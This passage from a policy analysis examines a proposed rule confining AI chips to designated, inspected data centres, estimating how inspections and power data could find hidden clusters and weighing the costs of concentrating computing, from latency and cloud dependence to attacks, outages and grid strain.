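2. Servers typically run at about 80% of their rating, so each chip accounts for about 1 kilowatt and 16 chips for about 16.
3. Cooling adds about 60%, for a total of 26 kilowatts.

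The cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 average American households, at 1.2 kilowatts each, which rules out ordinary homes. A small business with such a cluster on its own meter would stand out too, because the cluster runs around the clock, while most businesses use far less power at night. In one set of measurements, only 0.8% of the buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts had demand that steady.

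Utilities already find loads smaller than the cluster's. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of the cluster's load, and gave the police lists of suspected cannabis growers. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each with a load similar to that of a 16-chip cluster. The utility there cut the theft by more than 80%, mostly with smart meters. These cases are encouraging, but part of the Canadian method looked for unpaid electricity, so that part would not find a cluster whose owner paid for its power. The Sacramento scheme also led to a lawsuit over privacy.

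A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to spot. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to be candidates, and that inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them. If N is the number of candidate sites, m the number with hidden clusters and k the number of visits, then:

chance of finding at least one cluster = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 hidden sites. Suppose inspectors make 2,650 visits a year, or 5,300 in total:

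1. The chance that one visit finds a cluster is 131 ÷ 235,000, or about 1 in 1,800.
2. The chance that all 5,300 visits miss is (1 − 131/235,000)⁵³⁰⁰, or about 5%.
3. The chance of finding at least one cluster is therefore about 95%.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so 2,650 is realistic. But inspectors would have a 77% chance of finding at least one cluster in the first year, and over two years they would expect to find only about three of the 131. They would need to trace the rest from those few, through payments, network records or the people involved.

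MIRI's draft lets people own up to 16 H100-equivalents, so finding a cluster that small wouldn't prove a violation. Inspectors would also have to show that its chips were working with others elsewhere or had been used to exceed a limit on training.

Detecting smaller runs takes many more inspections because they need fewer hidden sites. The table shows how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one 16-chip cluster within two years.

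| Operations in the run | Hidden sites | Visits a year if all succeed | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |

Random inspections are a good way to enforce a high ceiling but a very poor way to enforce one as low as MIRI's 10²⁴. A single cluster of 16 H100s could reach that ceiling in two years, so inspectors would have to visit 95% of the candidates in that time, or about 112,000 a year.

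The calculation assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, that nobody generates power off the grid, and that every visit to the right site finds the cluster. The first two assumptions are reasonable for a government searching its own territory for private offenders. They are much less reasonable for a foreign inspector who suspects the host government, since that government may control the meters and the power stations. If only half of visits to the right site found the cluster, inspectors would need to make twice as many visits.

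Parshall also assumes that inspectors know how big the hidden clusters are and can rule out smaller businesses because the extra load would be obvious. If inspectors don't know the size, detecting a run of 10²⁶ takes about 6,750 visits a year. The second assumption is also generous. In a test using data from 804 real meters, a simple check for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use missed 17–26% of the simulated clusters it should have caught. Adding those sites back to the list of candidates would nearly double the number of visits.

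More sensitive monitoring of power lines might narrow the search, because a cluster causes a sudden rise in demand when it switches on, but so does a lot of other equipment. One false alarm a day on each of the country's roughly 200,000 local power lines would give officials six million to check every month.

Even a 95% chance of discovery wouldn't deter everyone. In a simple model that Parshall borrows from research on inspections, evasion is worthwhile if the chance of escaping times the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught times the penalty. At 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the penalty. At those odds, the threat of prison would deter most company executives, but it might not deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage.

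### How long a threshold lasts

Better algorithms help people outside the designated sites as well as those inside them. Barnett cites rates of improvement from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, the computing needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in between 1.1 years (log 100 ÷ log 60) and 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, one of equal ability would take 10²⁴ with the algorithms available by some point between 2028 and 2031, and a single exempt cluster could train it in two years. Legislators could hardly know whether their rule would work for about one year or four.

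Inspections would become inadequate well before then. The number of operations needed for a given model falls tenfold in 2.1 years at the lower rate and in about seven months at the higher one. If it fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the number of random visits needed would rise from about 2,650 to 24,100 a year.

Cheaper hardware shortens these times further. If computing per dollar also improves 1.37-fold a year, as Parshall assumes for today's market, the combined gain on a fixed budget is about 4.1-fold a year at the lower rate of algorithmic progress. A hundredfold gain then takes about 3.3 years instead of 4.2.

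Rapid progress does help the inspectors in one way, because it shortens the longest training run worth starting. A longer run would be overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods. Parshall's two-year limit assumes that governments have slowed research and investment. At today's rates, the limit would be about four and a half months. Someone attempting 10²⁶ operations would then need more than five times as many hidden sites. This would roughly make up for the inspectors having less time, so the number of visits a year would stay about the same.

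A government could lower its ceiling as algorithms improve, but this would cover more and more harmless models. It could also restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Barnett thinks it helps that relatively few people can advance the frontier, since a government might struggle to recruit them in secret. This advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research. Models that can already speed up AI research can do so without another large training run, as long as they have chips to run on.

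Some models also become more capable if they run for longer on each problem, so a model trained below the ceiling might reach a dangerous level through inference alone. If this took a lot of computing, it would probably have to happen in a designated site, where inspectors could at least see that the chips were busy. If it took less, a ceiling on training would not cover it.

### Running a model that already exists

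Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The largest unregistered cluster that MIRI's draft allows is sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so it could run a model of that size without being linked to any other site.

Nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted, so deletion doesn't solve the problem. During training, developers spread copies of a model over many chips and save earlier versions. Someone might have taken one of those copies out of the building before inspectors arrived. Barnett points out that the developer could extract the parameters from secure hardware more easily than any outside thief. Another government would therefore have little reason to believe a claim that the developer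 had destroyed the model, even if the claim was true.

If only a few people had received the model, police might stop it from spreading further. Once thousands had downloaded it, a government could contain it only by monitoring or removing every cluster able to run it. Barnett cites a RAND study of last resorts against AI systems that can spread by themselves. It considered shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but even these measures might fail.

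Restricting chips could still limit how widely people use a stolen or released model. If each copy needs 16 H100s, ten thousand copies need 160,000, which would be hard to buy, power and hide. This limit matters for harms that require a lot of inference, such as automating a large research programme, but much less if one copy is enough to help someone design a weapon.

A location requirement can therefore do more before a dangerous model exists than after. Barnett argues that preventing such a model from being trained would be far cheaper than controlling all the hardware that could run it. The argument is persuasive for models nobody has trained yet, provided governments can recognise in advance which training runs would produce dangerous ones. For existing models, governments would need other defences, such as better computer security or controls on dangerous materials.

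### Possible replies and what they cost

A limit on memory makes small clusters less useful for training, because it forces developers to train smaller models for longer. Parshall estimates that the limit in MIRI's draft would raise the number of hidden sites for a run of 10²⁶ operations from 131 to 298, and cut the inspections from 2,649 to 1,172 a year. For a run of 10²⁵, it would add only two sites. The limit also inconveniences people who aren't training models, such as a hospital that wants to run a large model on its own premises. And it is less effective against methods like the one Avraham and colleagues used, which divide the model so that no participant holds all of it.

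Registering chips would make it harder to assemble hidden clusters, but officials would have to track later sales and repairs, and would still miss many older chips. Barnett would go further and make new chips work only if their location is verified. That would make evasion much harder, but it amounts to an off-switch, with the security and political problems those bring. A register that included gaming cards would cover millions of people who pose no danger.

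Whistleblower rewards could help because many people would have to keep the secret. Electricians, technicians and employees at each site might notice an unusual installation. Suppose each of 131 sites had a 1% chance of being reported each year. The chance of at least one report in two years would be 1 − 0.99²⁶², or about 93%, almost as good as 5,300 random inspections. On the same assumption, a run at only 13 sites would have a 23% chance of being reported in two years. Paying rewards and checking false or malicious tips would cost money. Informants would also need protection, which a government running a secret project is unlikely to give them.

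Rahman concludes that registers, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it possible to monitor distributed training again. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled operator might avoid creating them.

Lowering the threshold for exempt clusters is the most direct response and probably the most intrusive. If the threshold were four H100-equivalents instead of 16, a hidden run would need four times as many sites. But more universities, small firms and hobbyists would have to register or give up their hardware, and each cluster would be harder to find. Four H100s with cooling draw about 6.5 kilowatts, and one draws about 1.6, a little more than an average American home. Electricity data would be of little use at that level, and inspectors would have to look inside people's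 houses.

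## What concentration costs and what else it brings

A location requirement would change little for the largest AI companies, since most of their chips already sit in big data centres. The burden would fall more on people who keep smaller clusters on their own premises and on countries with no suitable sites. Some drawbacks that critics mention, such as dependence on a few cloud providers, already exist because the market is concentrated, and the requirement would add to them. The earlier example of moving 150,000 H100s, about 1% of what manufacturers had delivered by November 2025, gives an idea of how much it would add.

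### Delay

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a user 6,000 km from the nearest designated site waits an extra 60 milliseconds for each round trip. Real connections are slower, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delays. Spain is about 6,000 km from Virginia, and the vendor Lyceum puts the round trip from Spain to the eastern United States at 81 milliseconds. A round trip from Europe to the West Coast takes 134 to 160 milliseconds.

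Whether users notice the delay from distance depends on the kind of work. *GORGO* (2026), a paper on sharing requests among distant data centres, divides the wait for a language model's first word into the time the chips take to process the prompt, the time messages spend travelling, and any time the request spends queueing behind others. The rest of the answer arrives as a stream, so distance adds delay only once, not for every word. The table uses round figures for how long each kind of work takes.

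| Work | Time without the delay | Added by 60 ms per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long training run | 30 days | Practically nothing |
| Written answer of 500 tokens, at 50 a second | 10 seconds | 0.6% |
| Agent making 200 model calls in a row, 5 seconds each | 17 minutes | 1.2% |
| Reply in a spoken conversation | 0.2 seconds | 30% |
| Robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second | 0.02 seconds | 300% |

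The delay in reaching a remote data centre would make spoken conversation with an AI somewhat worse, and it would be too long for steering a robot. But robots and cars carry their own chips, which fall well below the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty exempts. A factory that needed quick answers from a larger model could keep a small exempt cluster on site.

Providers can also recover some of the lost time by choosing where to send each request. A distant site with free chips can easily answer sooner than a nearby one with a half-second queue. The method in *GORGO* weighs each data centre's distance, its queue and whether it has already processed the earlier part of the conversation. At the 95th percentile, the level that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, this cut the wait for the first word by 6.9% to 15.5% and the time for the whole answer by 14.3% to 30.9%, compared with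 simpler methods.

Large datasets are more of a nuisance to upload. A genetics laboratory would need more than nine days to upload a petabyte at 10 gigabits per second, though it could send disks by courier instead.

### Renting, hosting and data that stay on the premises

Someone who uses chips all day would usually rather own them than rent them. The number of hours of use after which buying becomes cheaper is:

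break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (rental price per hour − running cost per hour)

An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. With cooling, it draws about 1.6 kilowatts, which costs 16 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the 2023 rental price of about $5 an hour, the buyer breaks even after nearly nine months of continuous use. At half that price, it takes a year and a half. These figures leave out staff, repairs and the building, so breaking even actually takes longer.

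A laboratory that ran 64 H100s continuously for four years would pay $5.6 million to rent them at $2.50 an hour each, or about $2.3 million to buy and power them. If it needed the chips only a fifth of the time, buying would take more than seven years to break even with renting at the same price, and the chips would be long out of date by then. That laboratory would be better off renting, and other customers could use the chips when it didn't need them.

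The extra cost therefore depends heavily on the design of the rule. Barnett's proposed limits on sales would make small buyers rent. Under MIRI's draft, the laboratory could keep its 64 chips and pay a monitored data centre to house them, which should cost much less than renting. It would still lose the convenience of having its own technicians nearby.

Universities had far less computing power than industry before anyone proposed a location requirement. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, reported in 2023 that the largest model built in academia had used 1% of the computing behind the largest from industry. A location requirement that came with a public computing centre might narrow the gap. But the Institute warns that public programmes can end up paying the dominant companies. The original proposal for a US National AI Research Resource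 would have amounted to one or a few contracts with big cloud providers.

Some researchers also need physical access to the hardware. The scientists who clamped a power probe onto an H200 could not have done so with a chip they rented remotely. MIRI's draft would exempt a single chip, but anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment on a thousand chips would need a designated site that let researchers in.

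Hospitals, banks and defence firms often keep data on their own premises. In 2025 organisations still ran as much of their computing on their own premises as in the cloud, 36% each, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Those figures cover all computing, most of which doesn't involve AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, a hospital could keep one server of eight H100s and run a fairly large model on it, but a hospital group with 50 chips in one place could not keep them there.

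Many of these organisations could send their data elsewhere if they had to. US health-privacy law, for example, allows hospitals to store patient records with a cloud provider under a suitable contract. Confidential computing would offer some further protection, but it would not help a defence firm whose contract forbids an outside operator from holding the data at all. A government would have to exempt such a firm or designate a secure site for it, and each exemption would give inspectors another place to check.

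### Dependence on a few providers

Amazon had 26% of the world's cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined 61% was slightly lower than the 63% TechTarget gives for a year earlier. Newcomers are catching up a little, with SpaceX at 3% and Anthropic and CoreWeave at 2% each.

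A location requirement alone would not change these shares much. If the owners of 150,000 H100s gave them up and rented the same number around the clock at $5 an hour each, they would pay $6.6 billion a year. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in that quarter, so the rent would add about 1% to annual spending at that rate. The three largest providers would receive about $4 billion of the rent if they kept their usual share.

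The effect on bargaining power could be larger. A customer who can buy chips has an alternative when a provider raises its prices, and a rule that made small users rent would remove that alternative. Changing provider is a poor substitute. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch in a year. Fees for moving data out, incompatible features and staff who know only one system deter them.

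Microsoft and Amazon each supplied between 30% and 40% of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if weak competition made prices 5% higher, British customers would pay about £500 million more a year, but it assumed the 5% rather than measuring it. Customers already bear the cost of weak competition without a location requirement.

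According to the CMA, AI had not changed competition in the cloud much by 2025, partly because few customers other than AI developers rented AI chips. Universities and hospitals that had to start renting chips under the requirement would enter a market that the CMA already considers uncompetitive.

Regulators can make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers without changing where the chips are. Microsoft and Amazon made voluntary commitments to the CMA in March 2026. Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reports that by October both had dropped their fees for moving data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to their rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wants them to simplify managing logins across several clouds. Its *Actions on cloud and business software* explains that the regulator uses informal methods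 for speed and can return to formal ones if they fail.

A government could go further and make such terms a condition of designation. For instance, it might require a site to house customers' own chips at published prices, or to let customers move their data elsewhere for free. The government would also need to keep the security conditions affordable. The CMA found that high capital costs and economies of scale already make it hard for new cloud providers to enter the market, and expensive security conditions would help the incumbents.

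### Countries without designated sites

Most countries have little AI computing of their own. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, surveyed the cloud regions, or groups of data centres, of six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. The regions were in 39 countries, and customers could rent Nvidia's main AI GPUs in 30 of those countries. Of the 101 regions with these GPUs, 27 were in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered H100s, then the best chips on the market. Africa had only one region with any of these GPUs, in South Africa.

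The count is three years old, and it leaves out private clusters, Google's TPUs and the number of chips in each region. The broad pattern probably still holds, since the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025. US export controls kept H100s out of China, but they don't explain why most other countries had none. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips reach the American market first, and that early demand there attracted further investment.

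A location requirement could write this pattern into law. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a state can enforce its rules on computing much more easily when the chips are on its own territory. A country with no designated site would have to rely on foreign governments for both access and enforcement. In June 2026 an American order to Anthropic cut off its models for customers everywhere within a day, which is a good reason for a country to want some chips at home.

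National programmes to buy computing have been small. The AI Now Institute notes that the UK planned in 2023 to spend £100 million, while Amazon announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone, roughly 280 times as much. At 2025 prices, £100 million would buy about 4,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or one year in 8-bit. That many chips would be useful for public research, but a country would still depend largely on the companies that train frontier models.

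A location requirement could accommodate such programmes by allowing every participating country a designated site, which could be its national computing centre, in return for admitting inspectors. National quotas set by Washington, as under the Diffusion Framework, give other countries more reason to look for alternatives.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. Its companies currently have few AI chips to export, and there is little sign that customers are moving to its cloud providers. Alibaba, the largest of them, had 4% of the world market in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence of how customers would respond to the requirement, which might drive them away but was not in force then. A treaty that included China would remove most of the incentive to switch, but an American rule that other countries resented would help Chinese chip makers as soon as they had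 enough chips to sell.

### Control over who may use AI

Whoever decides which sites may operate and who may use them could abuse that power. A cloud provider might refuse a start-up that competes with its own AI products. A government might deny computing to a newspaper or an opposition party. Abuse by the government is the greater worry, because a customer whom Google turns away can try Amazon, but no provider could legally serve a customer the regulator had banned.

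The danger grows with the regulator's discretion. According to the AI Now Institute, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind's predecessor, called in 2023 for chips to be sold only to firms that can show they comply with safe and ethical uses. An official would have to decide what counts as ethical, and a hostile one could use the test against critics. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations leaves much less room for such abuse, because the same limit applies to the government's supporters and opponents.

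Sastry and colleagues recommend several guardrails, including exemptions for small-scale computing, regular reviews of which hardware the rules cover, and procedural protections for the people affected. The AI Now Institute looks to the non-discrimination rules that governments have imposed on other infrastructure monopolies. Railways and telephone companies, for example, have long had to serve all customers on equal terms. A designated site could have a similar duty to any law-abiding customer. Parliament or Congress could also make the power expire every few years unless it voted to renew it, and require the regulator to publish how many customers it had refused and why.

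The exemption for small clusters may protect people better than any of these procedures. Sixteen H100s can run the largest open models, so a newspaper that lost its cloud account could carry on with its own hardware. The same exemption also lets people run dangerous models out of inspectors' sight. Supporters of a lower threshold have to weigh the extra control against the lost protection. That judgement depends partly on how far they trust the government, because procedural safeguards do little in a country whose courts can't overrule its leaders.

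### Theft and attack

Guarding a large site costs much less per chip than guarding a small one. Keeping two guards on duty day and night takes about ten people. At $80,000 each, they would cost $800,000 a year, more than the price of a 16-chip cluster. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same guards would cost less than 0.03% of the price of the chips a year.

A large site can also limit how fast anyone can copy a model out of it. A thief could send a terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open models, over a one-gigabit-per-second line in a little over two hours, but would need more than nine days if the site capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second. Even with that cap, the site could still send about 200,000 words of text every second. The cap would suit a site that only sends out written answers, but it wouldn't work for an ordinary cloud site, where customers move large files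 all the time.

But a shared site is also a more valuable target for thieves. Brookings considers this concentration of value one of the main new risks of frontier data centres, because they hold chips, software, training data and model parameters together. If five developers rented space in one building, a corrupt technician might gain access to all their models. Inspections would give more people access. Much of this risk already exists because frontier developers rent from the same few providers. The requirement would also bring smaller firms' secrets into these shared sites, though most of those secrets are now less well protected than they could be in a large data centre.

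On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable two. In September it told customers it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's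 *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Most customers were able to resume work in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach, because Amazon had sites in other countries and customers were free to use them. iMagazine's *Irańskie drony i absurdalne prawo* (2026), a Polish report, partly blames the permanent losses on "absurd" legal rules, presumably ones that kept some customers from storing copies abroad. A location requirement would need to avoid the same mistake. It could do so by letting customers switch to any other designated site in an emergency, without moving any chips.

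An attack would also create a gap in the chip register. Inspectors would struggle to count the chips until the site was safe to enter, and somebody might remove some before then. MIRI's draft would keep broken chips on the register, which would at least oblige the operator to explain any that went missing.

Operators can reinforce buildings, put them underground or defend them with jammers and anti-aircraft weapons. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, which could attack the power supply instead. Some of this protection would probably be worth the money for an AI data centre that costs $38 billion per gigawatt. It would not be feasible for chips in a university basement, although drones are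 unlikely to target them.

### Outages

Concentration changes the size of failures more than the average loss. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure each year. With the world's chips spread evenly over 100 sites, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, but each failure takes out only 1% of the chips. With four sites, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, but each failure takes out a quarter of them. The average loss is 1% of the chips a year in both cases. Better security might halve the chance of failure at the larger sites, but losing a quarter of the world's AI computing at once would still be far more disruptive than losing 1% at a time. An enemy would also be more likely to attack such an important site.

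A location requirement would leave hundreds of sites worldwide, which is far from this extreme. A small country with a single designated site would be much worse off. It could require two sites on different parts of its power grid, or agree with a neighbour to provide each other with emergency capacity.

Separate buildings don't prevent simultaneous failures when they all depend on the same software. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted services such as Snapchat and Signal, and some British banks, for much of the day. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and deleted the network address of a database that many other services relied on. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore everything, which is only 0.17% of a year. A university's own cluster may well be out of action for longer, but universities' clusters don't usually all fail at the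 same time.

This outage happened without any location requirement, and most of the companies it affected would never have owned AI chips. A requirement would make such outages somewhat worse if it moved hospitals and laboratories to the same provider. Those hospitals and laboratories could reduce the risk by keeping a contract with a second provider, but they would pay twice for some services and have to train staff on both systems.

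### Power grids

Large groups of data centres can also disturb the grid that supplies them. On 10 July 2024, a power line in northern Virginia suffered repeated faults, and around 60 data centres switched to their backup supplies almost simultaneously to protect their equipment. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back down. A single site with a million H100s draws about 1,000 megawatts before cooling, so one data centre could now cause a loss of similar size.

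Training also makes power demand swing. If chips draw 30% less power while they exchange results, demand from a 1,000-megawatt training run falls and rises by up to 300 megawatts about once a second. Grid operators can require large sites to install batteries that smooth out these swings, and to stay connected through short dips in voltage.

The requirement itself would add little to the strain. The 150,000 relocated H100s would typically draw about 150 megawatts before cooling, or 0.3% of the 48.5 gigawatts of AI data centres in one projection for 2030. Total electricity demand might even fall. Parshall assumes that cooling adds 60% to a small cluster's power consumption, while the largest operators report overheads of 10% to 20%. Moving all 150,000 chips could therefore save 60 to 75 megawatts.

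People who live near the host sites might oppose them despite a national saving. Brookings reports that some US counties have already imposed moratoriums on new data centres, and that bills for statewide ones are advancing with support from both parties. Opponents object to the effects on electricity prices, water and land, and to the small number of jobs created. If a government needed to expand its designated sites within 120 days, as MIRI's draft envisages, a county moratorium could block it. Operators can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants next to the data centre, but these plants depend on a limited supply of gas turbines and often need water too.

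## What a study of efficacy would have to measure

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a location requirement makes people comply with usage rules, because no government has enforced such a requirement for AI chips. Researchers have tested some of the technology involved, such as meters that detect AI training, and have estimated how many chips are smuggled.

The closest thing to an assessment of the alternatives is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which rates ten ways of checking on exported chips, all of which could start within about a year. It rates the likely effectiveness of on-site inspections, timed signals and requests to send in randomly chosen chips as high, that of customer checks and audits of how much computing a provider supplies as medium, and that of export document checks as low. But these ratings reflect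 the researchers' judgement "rather than empirical testing", and they concern exports. Timed signals would deserve a lower rating under a rule that named specific buildings, because they are rarely precise enough to distinguish one building from another.

Official figures don't provide a baseline either. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical way to check it. So nobody knows how often developers break such rules now.

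### A question that a study could answer

Whether a location requirement "works" depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A study would have to settle five things in advance, for example:

- **Usage rule:** no training run above 10²⁶ operations without approval.
- **Violator:** an American company that can afford 50,000 H100s and knows how inspectors work.
- **Chips:** all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents.
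- **Period:** two years from the date by which the chips have to be in designated sites.
- **Comparison:** customer checks and reporting at the sites where the chips are now.

The answer could depend on who is evading the rules and how long the study lasts. A government would be harder to catch than a company because it may control the electricity records and the police. A six-month study would miss small hidden clusters that need two years to finish a training run.

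Efficacy may also depend on cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for an "enforcement breaking point", a size below which a method stops working. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to locate the breaking point precisely, but a single average for all sites would have hidden the difference.

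Comparing the requirement with no rule at all would make it look better than it is, because designated sites would come with inspectors, meters and customer checks, most of which a government could introduce without moving any chips. A fair study would therefore compare four arrangements: existing sites with and without resident inspectors, and designated sites with and without them. If existing sites with inspectors did as well as designated sites with inspectors for the same money, the benefit would come from the inspectors rather than from moving the chips.

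Controls built into chips are harder to use as a comparison, because most of them still need research. A study that began now could include location verification, but it would have to rely on guesses about operation counters and off-switches.

### The weaker route

A company that knows roughly how good the checks are will do its forbidden training wherever the risk is lower, inside the designated sites or outside:

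P(caught) = the lower of P(caught inside) and P(caught outside)

This applies only if the company can do the run either inside or outside the designated data centres. If it can't get enough chips outside, or the run would be too slow or expensive there, its risk of being caught is P(caught inside).

The table compares four arrangements, using invented percentages.

| Arrangement | Chance of catching a run at a known site | Chance of catching a run elsewhere | Risk to an informed violator |
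|---|---|---|---|
| No rule or checks, only chance leaks | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Customer checks and reporting at existing sites | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Controls built into new chips | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Location requirement with inspectors | 80% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, the requirement raises an informed violator's risk of being caught from 10% under customer checks to 40%. The whole increase comes from the better chance of finding chips outside the designated sites. If that chance had stayed at 10%, perfect inspections at the designated sites would not have raised this violator's risk, though they would have caught careless violators. If the requirement had made outside computing too scarce for the run, the risk would have been 80%.

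### When the risk is high enough to deter

Suppose a violator who escapes makes a gain, and one who gets caught makes no gain and pays a penalty. On average, a violation is worth:

(1 − P(caught)) × gain − P(caught) × penalty

This is negative, so that a violator who cares only about the average should comply, when:

P(caught) > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Parshall takes this condition from Avenhaus and Canty's textbook on inspections. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forbidden model would be worth $1 billion to a company and the penalty is $2 billion. To deter the company, the risk has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. The requirement in the table, at 40%, would be enough, but customer checks and chip controls would not. If the model were worth $2 billion, the risk would have to exceed 50%, and none of the four arrangements would be enough.

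At these detection rates, replacing customer checks with the requirement changes a company's decision only if the penalty is between 1.5 and 9 times the gain from breaking the rule. The company would break the rule under either arrangement if the penalty were smaller, and comply under either if it were larger. Detection rates alone are therefore not enough to estimate how many violations the requirement would prevent. Congress might also achieve the same deterrence by raising the penalty to more than $9 billion and leaving the chips where they are, but that would not deter a start-up that could never pay it.

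Late detection makes deterrence harder. If the company is caught only after it has finished the model and made its $1 billion, it keeps the gain, and the condition for deterrence becomes P(caught) > gain ÷ penalty. The chance of being caught then has to exceed 50% instead of 33%, so the 40% chance under the requirement is no longer enough.

The cost of hiding chips can deter a company from breaking the rules even when detection is poor. Suppose the chance of being caught outside the designated sites is only 20%. With the same $1 billion gain and $2 billion penalty, a violation is worth 0.8 × $1 billion − 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million on average. If hiding the chips costs an extra $500 million, the company expects to lose $100 million and should comply. A study therefore has to measure how much evasion costs as well as how often it succeeds.

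Only the risk a violator believes it faces can deter it, as Parshall notes, so secret detection methods deter nobody. Researchers could ask company lawyers and security staff to estimate the risk, though people planning a violation are unlikely to answer honestly. Where inspectors search for hidden clusters at random, raising the risk may take relatively few extra visits. Parshall calculates that raising the chance of finding at least one cluster from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many visits. By the formula, this would deter violators who stood to gain up to 99 times the penalty, instead of up to 19 times.

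### The numbers the model needs

The amount of computing outside designated sites is one of the hardest numbers to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports accounted for nearly 300,000. To allow for the rest, Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. All else equal, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

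Epoch AI checked this against a separate estimate based on sales inside China, which was somewhat higher. The agreement is reassuring, but data on those sales are poor too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

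The share of computing at known sites is easier to estimate but still uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 15% from Epoch AI's database of large data centres, and the estimate had risen to 46% by December 2026. If a location requirement had taken effect during that time, a study might have wrongly credited it with the threefold increase.

Ownership data are more complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips will differ. The total can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected it after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An error of that size is 20 times the number of H100-equivalents needed to exceed 10²⁶ operations in a month.

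The table lists the best available figure for each quantity.

| Quantity | Best available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity covered | 46% at known large sites | Could be anywhere from 30% to 79% |
| Computing outside the sites | 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China | Rests on an assumed detection rate; leaves out lawful small clusters |
| Detection rate | Tests on up to eight chips, and simulations of whole sites | No test at a working data centre |
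| False-alarm rate | Three alarms in 2,000 simulated days | Depends on a home-made model of inference |
| Response time | Anthropic's same-day shutdown in June 2026 | A well-known company that didn't resist |
| Added cost to violators | Disguises that slowed training by 28% to 69% on one chip | Leaves out the cost of hiding a site |
| Added cost to lawful users | Prices for buying, renting and powering chips | No survey of owners who would have to move |
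| Threshold erosion | Computing needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year | Range too wide for long-term planning |

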